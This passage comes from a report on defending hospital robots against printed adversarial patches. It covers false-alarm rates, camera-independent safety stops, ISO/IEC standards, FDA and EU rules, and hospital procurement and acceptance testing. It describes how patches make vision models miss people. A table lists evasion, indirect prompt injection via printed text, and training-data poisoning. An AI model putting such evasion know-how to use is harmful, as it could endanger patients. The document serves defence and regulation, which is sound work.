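Suppose a real attack happens once in 1,000 days, the patch appears in 16 images as the robot approaches, and the software recognises it in 90% of them. Over the 1,000 days, the software would raise 360,000 false alarms and about 14 true ones, so roughly one alarm in 25,000 would be real. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, staff would get three or four false alarms a day and would soon stop checking the alarms.

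The software could wait until it has found a patch in three consecutive images before raising an alarm. If mistakes were independent, false alarms would drop to 360,000 × 0.001³ = 0.00036 a day, or about one every eight years. Three images take about 0.3 s, during which a robot moving at 0.8 m/s travels 24 cm.

However, mistakes in neighbouring images are correlated. The rule would filter out a brief flash of glare, but a poster that causes a false alarm in one image will probably do so throughout the robot's approach and again on every later trip. If the robot passes the poster 40 times a day, staff could still get 40 alarms. The rule also cannot distinguish a harmless poster from a patch, because both stay on the wall.

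Hospitals have many objects that could confuse these defences. One sign PAD looks for is an area that has little in common with its surroundings, which is also true of a health-campaign poster or a television screen on a wall. Patterned clothing is a more serious problem, because a defence that blacks out a child's colourful jumper removes part of the child from the picture. The tests described here relied mainly on general photograph collections, traffic signs and simulators, so they do not show how often such mistakes would happen on a ward. A manufacturer could find out by recording a robot's normal routes, with no attack, and counting the false alarms.

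It could also set the software to ignore posters at known places, but an attacker could then tape a patch over one of them. If the robot stops at every alarm, an attacker can halt it with anything that looks like a patch, even if it wouldn't fool the detector. *PatchCleanser* raises a similar objection to defences that only report an attack. If the software blacks out the suspicious area and the robot keeps going, the planner should treat that area as possibly occupied. A false alarm would then usually lead to a detour or a short wait.

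## Which safeguards outside the vision software limit the harm?

The best protection against a patch is a second way to stop the robot that does not use the vision model. If a laser scanner or a bumper can stop the wheels by itself, hiding a patient from the camera is not enough to cause a collision. But a scanner cannot detect an arm above its scanning plane, and no collision sensor can detect that a robot has gone to the wrong room.

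### A stop that does not depend on the camera

A learned vision model should not be the only safeguard protecting people from a robot, because a patch can make the model fail while the camera, computer and motors all work normally. A robot that only checks itself for faults would keep driving. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (The Robot Report, 2026), an article paid for by VicOne, which sells security testing for robots, makes this point. It separates functional safety, which deals with failures, from cybersecurity, which deals with deliberate manipulation. In practice the two overlap, since a safety function that the attack cannot reach helps against both failures and manipulation.

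ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the new safety standard for service robots, lists the minimum parts of protective sensing equipment: a sensing device, a device that controls or monitors it, and an output that switches something or passes on a safety signal. In a laser scanner, the sensing part measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. If anything is closer than the limit for that direction, the output makes the robot brake. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the standard for driverless trucks, calls this a protective stop. The vision software may slow the robot earlier, but in a well-designed robot it cannot cancel the stop.

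Suppose the vision model misses one person in 100 and the scanner misses one in 1,000. If these failures are unrelated, both miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. A patch that always defeats the camera raises this to one in 1,000, whereas a robot with only the camera would miss everyone. The scanner cannot detect an arm above its plane, so in that case the patch removes the only protection.

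A designer can also remove this independence by accident. A robot may have to shrink the area its scanner protects to pass through a doorway or approach a charger. If the software shrinks the area whenever the vision model recognises a charger, a patch that imitates one could switch off part of the protection. Only safety-rated signals, such as one from a sensor built into the charger, should be able to change the protected area.

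Restarting automatically after a stop can also endanger patients. If a scanner stops the robot in front of a patient who then falls and lies below the scanner's plane, the scanner would detect a clear path and the robot would drive into the patient. ISO's truck standard includes requirements on avoiding automatic restart, and the service-robot draft has a clause on restart interlocks.

### What each safeguard catches and misses

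| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Anything solid in its plane | Objects above or below the plane |
| Bumper | Contact at the height of the bumper | The first impact, and contact higher up |
| Speed limit | Misled software that orders too high a speed | A slow collision that makes a patient fall |
| Force limit on an arm | A hard push or squeeze | A light pull on a drip line, or the wrong medicine |
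| Motion sensor on an ultraviolet robot | Someone who moves within its view | Someone who lies still or is behind furniture |
| Door interlock on an ultraviolet robot | Someone who opens the door | Someone already in the room |
| Limit on a surgical tool's workspace | A movement out of the permitted area | A wrong movement inside it |

None of these safeguards would detect a delivery to the wrong room, because the robot can drive there without hitting anything. Detecting that error takes a separate check, such as a nurse scanning the patient's wristband before giving the medicine.

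**Scanners.** A scanner misses anything that overhangs its scanning plane, and one mounted 20 cm above the floor can also miss the hand of someone who has fallen. The protected area has to allow for people walking towards the robot. A robot that travels at 0.8 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and slows by 1 m/s every second needs 0.4 m and 0.9 s to stop. A patient approaching at 1 m/s covers 0.9 m in that time, so the scanner has to protect about 1.3 m ahead. Designers can take approach speeds from an existing machinery standard, but under the service-robot draft they should consider whether such data suit elderly people and children.

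A bumper prevents crushing only if the robot can stop within the depth to which the bumper compresses. With the same reaction time and braking, the stopping distance is 40 cm at 0.8 m/s but only 7.5 cm at 0.3 m/s. ISO distinguishes the force that triggers a bumper from the force the bumper still applies once the robot has stopped. The second force matters when a patient is trapped against a wall. A "virtual bumper" is a non-contact sensor, and under ISO's definition its signal may make the robot stop, slow down or change its path, so a robot advertised as having one won't necessarily stop.

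**Speed and force limits.** An independent monitor can measure wheel speed and stop the robot if it exceeds a limit. Halving the speed cuts the robot's kinetic energy to a quarter and gives a patient more time to step aside. But the monitor doesn't detect people, and in crash tests by Paez-Granados and Billard, slow impacts did not make falls safer. The card-picking arm that Jia and colleagues attacked had force limits, but its gripper still closed on a person's hand.

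The door tablet for UVD Robots' Model B, an ultraviolet robot, is a good design because the lamps also go off if the tablet fails, for example when its battery runs out. But it guards only the door it hangs on, so if the room has a second door, perhaps through a shared bathroom, staff have to secure that one too.

A controller can keep a surgical tool within a set boundary by calculating the tip's position from sensors in the arm's joints. If the tip continues at 20 mm/s for 0.1 s after reaching the boundary, it overshoots by 2 mm, so the boundary must be at least that far from an artery. Breathing moves the tissue, so the boundary has to move with it. If a vision model draws the boundary, one misread image could both misdirect the tool and misplace the boundary. A surgeon's approval can help. In bone surgery with the ROBODOC system, the software plans a path from medical images, and the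 surgeon approves the path before monitoring the robot (Chinzei, 2019, *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*).

### What the standards cover

Three international standards deal with person detection or protective stops on robots like these. Each covers a different group, and two were under revision in mid-2026.

| | ISO 3691-4 | ISO 13482 | IEC 80601-2-77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | Second, June 2023 | First, 2014; second awaiting approval | First, 2019, amended in 2023; second in draft |
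| Robots covered | Driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots | 2014: personal care robots. New edition: service robots in personal and professional use | Surgical equipment with a powered mechanism that places or moves an invasive instrument |
| Detecting people | Requirements and tests for detecting people in the truck's path | New edition: requirements for sensing objects | Relies on staff to watch for danger |
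| Stopping | A protective device triggers a protective stop | New edition: requirements for stopping, braking and restarting | A person or the system can trigger a protective stop and later resume |
| Left out | Added hazards in public zones, and radiation | New edition: medical devices, and trucks covered by ISO 3691-4 | No requirements specific to autonomy or image guidance |

The truck standard, ISO 3691-4, fits hospital corridors poorly. ISO defines a public zone as a space open to people without specific training, instruction or awareness, which describes patients and visitors. For the added hazards in such zones, it refers readers to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. But the draft of the new ISO 13482 excludes trucks covered by ISO 3691-4, so a manufacturer has to work out which standard applies to a delivery robot that shares corridors with patients. A declaration that a robot meets ISO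 3691-4 does not by itself show that anyone assessed its encounters with patients and visitors. The truck standard also does not cover hazards from non-ionising radiation, such as a disinfection robot's ultraviolet light, or the additional hazards of work with specific hygiene requirements.

ISO's catalogue page for the new edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics*, listed the edition as a final draft in the approval phase, so hospitals should check which edition a manufacturer used. A robot arm adapted from a factory product may come with a third kind of certificate, for industrial robots, but the current standard for those robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes medical and healthcare robots.

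The truck standard refers to two standards for light-based detectors, both for devices that emit their own light, such as laser scanners. The service-robot draft refers to all parts of that series and to a general specification for safety-related sensors, which leaves more room for other technologies. A manufacturer could in principle build a safety-rated camera, but it would have to show that the camera detects people reliably enough for the job. That would be hard if the camera used a learned model with a known weakness to patches.

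Under the service-robot draft, how reliable a safety function must be depends on how severe an injury could be, how probable the hazardous event is and whether the person could avoid it. A frail patient would be injured more severely and is less able to step away. The probability of a patch attack is harder to estimate because the attacker can choose the place and time. The truck standard covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but whether that includes a patch attack is debatable, since nobody has reported one in a hospital.

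IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019), the surgical standard, takes a different approach because the equipment has to touch the patient. It requires that no unacceptable risk arise if either the surgeon's essential information or the control of the instrument's movement deteriorates. A patch or altered video that misled a learned policy could affect both. But the standard assumes that a surgeon keeps some control or supervision. Chinzei, who led the project, wrote in a personal capacity that the draft standard had no requirements specific to autonomy because more experience was needed first.

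Later changes look minor for this purpose. The final draft of the 2023 amendment, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), mainly updates references and the colours of indicator lights. The draft second edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), now excludes radiotherapy equipment from its scope.

### Comparing the camera with the laser

A printed patch changes colours but hardly changes shapes, so on a robot with a camera and a laser scanner, it usually makes the vision model's output conflict with the scanner's measurements. If the scanner detects something solid in a doorway that the model reports as empty, a patch may be hiding a person. If the model reports a person where the scanner measures free space, a patch may have created a false obstacle. Either mismatch can also occur without an attack. The model may not recognise a new kind of trolley, or a patient may be leaning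 into the robot's path above the scanner's plane, so a mismatch is a good reason for the robot to slow down but only weak evidence of an attack.

The safest rule is that either sensor can stop the robot and neither can cancel the other's stop. This causes some unnecessary stops. If the scanner causes one on 1% of trips and the camera on 5%, and the causes are unrelated, about 6% of trips include at least one (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). A patch that the camera mistakes for a person could cause a stop on every trip that passes it. Requiring both sensors to detect an obstacle before the robot stops would avoid most of these stops, but a patch that hid a person from the camera would then also keep the scanner from stopping the robot.

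Some robots may instead feed both kinds of data into one learned model. This is a less reliable safeguard, because the model may have learned to give the picture more weight than the laser data, so a patch could override a correct distance measurement. A developer can test for this by adding a patch to the picture, leaving the laser data unchanged, and checking whether the model still detects the person.

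An attacker who wants to fool both a camera and a lidar sensor has to change an object's shape as well as its colours. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), a study of self-driving cars, did this with 3D-printed objects in computer-optimised shapes. Software that combined camera and lidar data failed to detect the objects in over 90% of cases, and in simulation a car hit the object every time. A path may therefore be blocked even when both sensors indicate that it is clear.

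That attack applies only partly to hospitals. It hid the printed object itself, not a person standing nearby. It also fooled software that recognises objects in laser data, whereas a safety scanner that stops for anything solid has no recognition step. This is a good reason to keep the protective stop simple, even if the navigation software combines sensor data in more complex ways.

### When stopping does harm

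A protective stop is usually the right first response to a person in the robot's path, but staying stopped can also cause harm, so the designer has to choose a safe state for each situation.

Safety software may detect an unexpected movement while a learned policy is passing a needle through tissue. If the arm freezes, the patient's breathing keeps pulling the tissue against the needle, and if it goes slack, the instrument's weight may drag on the stitch. Automatic withdrawal could be worse, because the software that misread the image would also choose the exit path. The patient is under anaesthetic and cannot react, and Chinzei points out that an event that is harmless outside the body can be fatal inside it.

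The surgical standard's protective stop suits this case fairly well. It stops the movement but leaves the system able to resume, so the surgeon can look at the tissue and decide what to do. IEC notes that the stop can also switch off an instrument's energy supply, which matters if the instrument cuts with electric current. A protective stop differs from an emergency stop, and staff need to know which button triggers each.

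In a corridor, the robot could block someone else's care. Sorokoletova and Iocchi describe an intensive care unit where staff suddenly rush to a patient's bed, which a robot's planner would not have predicted. In their simulated system, a robot that backs out of a blocked corridor waits until the person has passed or a time limit runs out, then carries on. A false person created by a patch on the wall would never pass, so the robot would wait until the time limit ran out. Another of the planner's modes is based on people continuing to move, and in that mode the robot can keep waiting for someone who has stopped, even when there is another way round.

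A hospital robot therefore needs a second response after it stops. It could move slowly to the side of the corridor with its scanner still active, or release its wheels so that staff can push it away. The service-robot draft has clauses on moving a robot in an emergency and on robots that use lifts. A robot that stops in a lift doorway holds the doors open and may delay a patient who needs the lift. If its scanner detects a clear path, the robot should finish driving out before it waits for help.

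A robot carrying urgent medicine should report its location to the ward, and a nurse should be able to open its drawer without the network. The hospital can avoid most of this risk by having a person deliver urgent medicines.

### What a human supervisor can do

A person watching the robot's video can still see a patient whom a printed patch hides from the vision model. But that person has to be looking at the right moment, which lasted only 1.6 s in the earlier example of a delivery robot. A remote operator who watches 20 robots in turn sees each one only 5% of the time. Software could alert the operator to a problem, but a successful patch produces no fault to report. Staff in the corridor have a better view of the patient, but they are busy with other work.

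Supervision is closer in surgery, where someone watches throughout. Chinzei explains that in keyhole surgery the surgeon has to concentrate on the view inside the patient and cannot also watch the robot's arms outside. The standard therefore lets an assistant or nurse monitor the arms and react. These staff are trained on the equipment but are not robotics experts, and they may not recognise an odd movement as the start of a failure.

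Chinzei also warns that more autonomy can make operators lose track of what a system is doing, which has contributed to fatal accidents in aviation. This would be a particular problem for a learned surgical policy that works well nearly all the time, because the surgeon would have little practice taking over and might need longer than the half second assumed in the earlier example.

A supervisor is more useful if the robot has to wait for approval than if the supervisor has to interrupt it. A surgeon who confirms each stitch before the robot starts it has time to look, and so does a nurse who must approve a dose. But each approval takes time, and if requests for approval are too frequent, people may start to approve without looking.

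## What must manufacturers show to regulators?

Makers of surgical robots must analyse security threats and show regulators how they control them. A printed adversarial patch could be one of those threats, but none of the main US or EU rules for hospital robots requires manufacturers to test their robots with one. Makers of delivery robots have less to show, because a robot that carries medicine is usually not a medical device.

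### Which robots are medical devices

In both the US and the EU, a product's legal category depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is what the manufacturer sells it to do. US law defines a medical device roughly as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar definition. A surgical robot clearly meets both definitions. A delivery robot could break a patient's hip, but it normally meets neither definition because moving medicine does not itself treat anyone. By the same reasoning, Moxi 2.0, a delivery robot with an arm, is probably ordinary machinery in law.

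Whether other robots count as medical devices can depend on what they are sold to do. A monitoring robot sold to detect a dangerous heart rhythm would be a medical device, but the same robot sold to patrol corridors probably would not. In the EU, a product made specifically to disinfect medical devices is itself a medical device, but one that disinfects rooms generally is not.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not normally review a delivery robot before sale. Product-liability and workplace-safety laws still apply to the robot's maker, but they do not require the maker to send the FDA a security file.

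### What the FDA requires for a surgical robot

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect in March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The agency explains how it applies the law in FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a final guidance document. It interprets the second condition broadly, so a USB port is enough. The applicant must provide:

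- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way to handle reports from outside researchers;
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, including software updates;
- a list of the device's software components, known as a software bill of materials.

These duties are binding. Most of the guidance is not, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way.

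Section 524B applies when a maker seeks permission to sell the robot. Da Vinci systems have taken the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A learned surgical policy might have no equivalent and need a different type of application, which section 524B also covers. The section does not cover an application to run a clinical trial, which is probably how a learned policy would first reach patients. For trials, the FDA recommends a software list, descriptions of the security design and a mention of cyber risks in the consent form. It says a full risk assessment and test results may help but does not specifically recommend them.

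### Where a patch fits in the guidance

The FDA recommends that makers build a threat model, an organised account of what could attack the device and how the design responds. One of its examples assumes that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter data on it. That covers a video-stream attack like the one Jin and colleagues studied. The FDA gives no matching example in which the adversary controls what the camera sees.

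The FDA's advice on incoming data comes closest to addressing manipulated sensor input. The agency warns that cryptographic checks "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity", and recommends also checking that outside data follow the expected format and, where appropriate, stay within safe limits. An image of a printed patch would pass all these checks because it comes from the robot's own camera, the file is well formed and every pixel has a normal value.

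Patches may fall within the FDA's guidance, though a manufacturer could argue otherwise. The FDA defines cybersecurity as preventing "unauthorized access, modification, misuse or denial of use", along with unauthorised use of information. Someone who tapes up a poster has not logged in to anything or altered any stored data, but the poster might count as misuse. Two other parts of the guidance also make patches hard to ignore.

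The FDA holds that nobody can calculate the probability of a security incident from past records, so manufacturers should assess how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. The lack of reported patch attacks on hospital robots would therefore not be enough reason to leave such attacks out of the assessment. A manufacturer could still argue that the attack is hard to carry out, for example because a laser scanner would stop the robot anyway.

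The second concerns software faults that the maker has decided not to fix. A fault that appears occasionally in normal use may be acceptable, but the FDA points out that an attacker could learn to trigger it continuously. A patch attack on a detector fits this description well. A model that misses one person in 1,000 might pass an ordinary safety review, but a patch could make it miss everyone standing in a particular doorway.

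If the manufacturer includes patches in the threat model, the FDA recommends evidence that each safeguard against them works. It also recommends tests with "malformed and unexpected inputs", which could include an image containing a patch. But a manufacturer could satisfy that wording by sending corrupted files to the software, without testing a printed patch in front of the camera.

Updates are a weak point. The FDA asks for less documentation for changes it considers generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including algorithm changes that don't alter the software's structure or connections. A retrained vision model could fit that description, yet retraining can make a model more or less vulnerable to adversarial patches. The FDA does intend to consider known security concerns for every type of change.

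A second document, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is more explicit about attacks on learned models, but it is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, a law firm's summary, lists the threats that the FDA asks makers of cyber devices to address in the draft. These include model evasion, which means using inputs such as a printed patch to fool a trained model. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, which covers documents it will publish if resources allow.

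*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device makers, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA reviewers' security questions about AI. Its examples are about training data and access to personal data, so they are not evidence that reviewers ask about adversarial patches.

### What the European Union requires

Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, with risk management that includes information security. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. As in the United States, the wording on access fits network intrusion better than a printed adversarial patch, but the general duty to reduce risks is broad enough to include a patch.

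The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is the only one of these laws to name adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and makers must take measures against such inputs where appropriate. The article does not set a pass mark or describe a test.

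A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when and how Article 15 applies. datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. A hospital robot would be in this group only if it had a listed use, such as triaging emergency patients. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

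A learned policy that controls a surgical robot's instrument would be high-risk under the AI Act, because the robot needs an outside assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. Article 15 of the Act would then apply from 2 August 2028. A da Vinci that a surgeon steers throughout is not high-risk merely because it is a robot, since it would also need an AI system that the Act covers. The official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets the Commission limit some AI Act duties, including Article 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits. It would struggle to justify a limit on duties concerning adversarial examples, because the Medical Device Regulation does not mention them.

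**Delivery robots.** Under the Omnibus, the AI Act does not apply directly to products covered by the Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Article 15 therefore will not apply directly to delivery robots on either of the two dates. The Commission may instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027.

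The Machinery Regulation already requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it. This wording fits a printed patch better than rules about unauthorised access do, because it does not depend on how the attacker reaches the machine. Years of published demonstrations make it harder for a manufacturer to call the attack unforeseeable, even if nobody has attacked a hospital robot this way.

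A manufacturer's obligations depend largely on whether the vision model counts as a safety component. Under the Omnibus, AI counts if its failure would endanger people, but not if it is used only for convenience or efficiency. A detector therefore qualifies if it is the only thing that stops a robot from hitting a patient. If a safety-rated scanner would stop the robot anyway, the manufacturer can argue that the detector only makes the route smoother. That argument fails for anything above the scanner's plane, because the scanner cannot detect it.

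Even a safety component does not always need an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. It is debatable whether this includes models that learn only before sale, like most of the detectors described earlier. If it does not, the maker of a delivery robot may be able to do its own assessment.

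### Duties after sale

Manufacturers must continue their security work after the robot is sold, because new attacks appear and public models change. Section 524B requires makers of cyber devices to release updates on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risk. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests at intervals, such as once a year.

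These rules suit faulty code better than a weakness in a trained model. Aethon released fixes for the JekyllBot:5 flaws within about a week. To fix a model's weakness to adversarial patches, the manufacturer might have to collect new images, retrain the model and check that it has not become worse at finding people. In the meantime, the manufacturer could lower the robot's speed or switch off the affected function.

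The software bill of materials could help if it named any public vision model the maker started from. When researchers published an adversarial patch against that model, the maker and its customers would know which robots to check.

Medical device manufacturers must also report serious injuries, normally within 30 days in the United States and 15 days in the EU. The report would probably not mention an adversarial patch unless the manufacturer had looked for one.

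For delivery robots in the EU, the main after-sale security duties will come from the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements but exempts medical devices. It requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

### Using NIST's taxonomy to analyse the threat

A threat model that covers only networks will miss printed patches. A 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can help manufacturers avoid this. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The table applies these categories to a hospital robot.

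| Attack on the robot | NIST category | What the attacker controls | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch in a corridor | Evasion | Part of what the camera sees | A wrong detection or movement |
| Altered video during surgery | Evasion | The image data | A wrong movement |
| Printed instruction | Indirect prompt injection | Text that the model reads | An action the operator did not ask for |
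| Sign that causes long reasoning | Availability attack | Text that the model reads | A late decision |
| Tampered training pictures | Poisoning | Part of the training data | A hidden weakness in the finished model |

For each row, the maker would then consider white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks. A robot built on a public detector needs a white-box analysis. If the detector is private, the maker should at least test patches computed on similar public models.

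Manufacturers have to rank the attacks by danger to patients themselves, because the taxonomy does not. This means tracing each wrong output through the planner, the scanner and the brakes.

### Should regulators require a patch test?

The table summarises how far each rule reaches as of October 2026. All of them leave the choice of test to the maker.

| Rule | Status | Robot it mainly affects | Wording that could cover a patch |
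|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | In force | Surgical | Reasonable assurance that the device is secure |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, mostly non-binding | Surgical | Threat models and unexpected inputs |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Surgical, with a learned policy | Model evasion |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Surgical | Risk management, including information security |
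| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from August 2028 | Surgical, with a learned policy | Adversarial examples |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Delivery | Foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties |

Regulators have reason to require a physical test because analysis alone poorly predicts what a printed patch will do. In tests by Schack and colleagues, digital copies did not accurately predict the effect of coloured light, and in the traffic-sign tests, researchers had to drive cars past the stickers to find out which one they fooled. Manufacturers also have little reason to search hard for a failure that would delay their product.

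However, a test with a fixed set of patches would soon be out of date, and manufacturers could train their models to pass it. A certificate from such a test could give hospitals false confidence, because some defences fail against unfamiliar patches. Testing every robot would also waste money on those whose cameras do not affect their movement.

Regulators could avoid most of these problems by specifying the required result and letting an independent tester choose the patches. The tester would have access to the vision model, print new patches for it and drive the complete robot, with all its safeguards on, towards a dummy. Runs with a random pattern would serve as a control. If the robot never hit the dummy in n independent runs, the tester could be 95% confident that the true collision rate under those conditions was below about 3/n. Sixty runs without a collision would therefore rule out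 rates above about 5% at that confidence level, and 300 would rule out rates above about 1%.

Regulators could reasonably require an adversarial patch test for robots that rely on a learned camera model to avoid people or to move an instrument inside a patient. For other robots, a written explanation of why a wrong camera output cannot cause harm should be enough, provided the manufacturer has tested the safeguard it relies on. The FDA already asks for penetration-test reports that state the testers' independence, methods and findings, and patch-test reports could use the same format. In the EU, the Omnibus requires the Commission to request technical standards for high-risk AI without undue delay, and one of these standards could set out the patch test.

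## What should a hospital do before, during and after a suspected attack?

No regulator yet requires a patch test, so a hospital that wants to know how its robots react to printed patterns has to ask the supplier for one. Most other preparations also help with ordinary faults. Staff must be able to stop the robot, do its work by hand and save the evidence, and they can do all three before anyone knows whether the cause is a patch or a dirty lens.

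Searches found no published hospital playbook for a printed patch, so the advice here adapts three broader, voluntary guides. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organisations and suppliers that advises the government, published two of them, a supplier guide called *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) and a governance guide called *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). The third is the *Medical Device Cybersecurity Regional Preparedness and Response Companion Guide* (2022), which the research organisation MITRE wrote under contract with the FDA.

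| Published advice | What has to change for a patch |
|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of medical devices, with locations and software components (MITRE) | Include delivery and disinfection robots, which are usually not medical devices, and record what each camera decides |
| Collect logs that help tell a cyberattack from another malfunction (MITRE) | Save camera images too, because a patch leaves no trace in network records |
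| Preserve the model's weights, settings and logs before any repair (Health Sector Coordinating Council) | Preserve the sheet of paper and record the lighting |
| Appoint leads for security, clinical safety, AI, privacy, law, communications and the supplier (Health Sector Coordinating Council) | Add facilities and physical-security staff, who look after the walls |

The last change may be the hardest, because a patch is a physical object that causes a software failure. Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share information on threats, has reported gaps in coordination between cyber and physical security teams. MITRE's fuller playbook recommends including facilities staff and clinicians in exercises, according to HIPAA Journal.

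The Health Sector Coordinating Council also has a checklist for cyberattacks, but 24x7's *HSCC Creates Operational Continuity Checklist Navigating Cyberattacks* describes it as a tool for an extended outage across a whole organisation, whereas a patch might affect one corridor. Guidance more relevant to robots may follow, since the council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) announced work on incident playbooks and on AI built into devices.

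### What to ask and what to put in the contract

The hospital should first list every robot function that depends on a camera, along with the robot's routes, its software version and any other sensor that can stop it. One robot may need several entries. For example, it might use its camera to slow down near people and to read door numbers, but use a laser scanner for emergency stops.

The supplier guide grades AI systems from low to critical impact. The critical grade covers near-autonomous decisions that affect patient safety, so it would fit a robot that relies on its camera alone to avoid patients. A robot with a scanner that can stop it independently of the camera might reasonably get a lower grade.

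One of the guide's questions for suppliers is which controls prevent "data poisoning or adversarial inputs". A supplier could answer by describing how its software rejects corrupted files, so the hospital should ask about printed patterns by name. Besides the questions about the vision model raised earlier, it could ask:

- What does the robot do if its camera misses a person for two seconds?
- Has anyone tested the complete robot with patches computed for its own model, and how often did it fail?
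- Which images and decisions does the robot record, and can the hospital copy them without the supplier's help?
- Does pressing the emergency stop or switching off the power erase any of them?
- Can the supplier restore an earlier software version, and how quickly?

The contract should specify which images the robot keeps. A robot that saves ten images a second at 100 kB each produces 36 GB in a ten-hour day. A rolling record of the last 30 minutes needs only 1.8 GB, and the robot could save it permanently whenever someone presses the emergency stop or the scanner detects an obstacle that the camera missed. The images will show patients, so the contract should also limit who may see them.

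The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers sample contract clauses that suit robots fairly well. Under these clauses, the supplier would give 30 days' notice of planned updates, and the hospital could delay or reject an update that fails its checks. The supplier would also help restore the previous version if an update causes trouble, and would share test results, including those for resistance to adversarial inputs. After an incident, the supplier would provide logs and forensic support. It would also help contain and fix the problem at no extra charge.

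The sample clause gives a supplier two hours to report a critical incident and 24 hours to report others, while the governance guide allows up to 72 hours for a compromised model. The hospital should ask for the shorter limits for a robot that moves among patients, because a robot that makes 40 trips a day would make 120 more in 72 hours.

MITRE suggests that hospitals arrange to borrow replacement devices from the supplier. This helps if a motor breaks, but a borrowed robot with the same vision model would be vulnerable to the same adversarial patch.

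A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get all these terms. Access to the images and the right to go back to an earlier version are probably the most important, because without them the hospital depends on the supplier's account of what happened.

### Posters, stickers and lenses

A patch can look like an ordinary poster, so checking whether a notice belongs where it is posted is easier than judging its pattern. Facilities staff can photograph each notice board on a robot's route and mark every approved sheet with a date and department name. On regular rounds, they can compare the boards with the photographs and take down anything unapproved.

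Staff checking for adversarial patches should start with the doors and end walls that face an approaching robot, and check large posters before small ones. They should also check trolleys and parked equipment, which can carry stickers. Banning all paper from corridors would be excessive, and staff would soon ignore the ban.

Whoever cleans the robot should check its lenses for marks, film and stickers each morning. A nearly transparent film is easy to miss, so the robot should also photograph the same wall every morning. If a blurred spot appears in the same place in every photo and remains after cleaning, the robot should stay out of service until a technician has examined the camera.

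Staff also need a short briefing on what to report, such as a robot that passes people without slowing or stops repeatedly at one spot. They should know where the emergency stop is and never step in front of a robot to test it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends giving clinicians an easy way to report AI problems, separate from ordinary IT requests. A single phone number for robot problems would also help the hospital notice when two wards report the same thing.

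### Doing the robot's work by hand

| Service | Manual fallback | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and specimen delivery | A porter or nurse carries them | Spare staff time, keys to the robot's drawers and a list of urgent items |
| Ultraviolet disinfection | Staff clean the room by hand and keep it closed until they finish | Cleaning supplies and a record of which rooms the robot completed |
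| Patient monitoring | Nurses check patients in person | A list of patients who depend on the robot's alerts |
| Telepresence | A phone or video call, or a doctor on site | A charged device and contact numbers |
| Learned surgical function | The surgeon takes over | Instruments and staff for finishing without it |

One hospital told MITRE that its plan for a computer failure relied on paper records, but it had not ensured it would have enough paper. A plan to replace delivery robots with porters could similarly fail if it doesn't allow for the porters' time. If a robot makes 40 trips a day and a porter needs ten minutes for each, replacing it takes nearly seven hours of work a day. The hospital could limit deliveries to urgent ones on the first day, but retraining the vision model may take weeks.

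The governance guide recommends testing manual fallbacks at least once a year and estimating the effects of outages lasting an hour, a day, three days and a week. It also warns that staff can lose skills they no longer practise. Nurses who have never opened the robot's drawer without the network should practise doing so before a patient needs medicine from it during an outage.

### An acceptance test with the supplier

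Before a robot enters service, the hospital and supplier can test it against an adversarial patch in a closed area, with dummies in place of people. Everyone stays behind a barrier, and one person is ready to press a remote emergency stop. The supplier or an independent tester provides the patch, because the hospital is unlikely to have the model or the skills to compute one.

The test compares four conditions:

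1. No sheet, to show whether the robot normally recognises the dummy.
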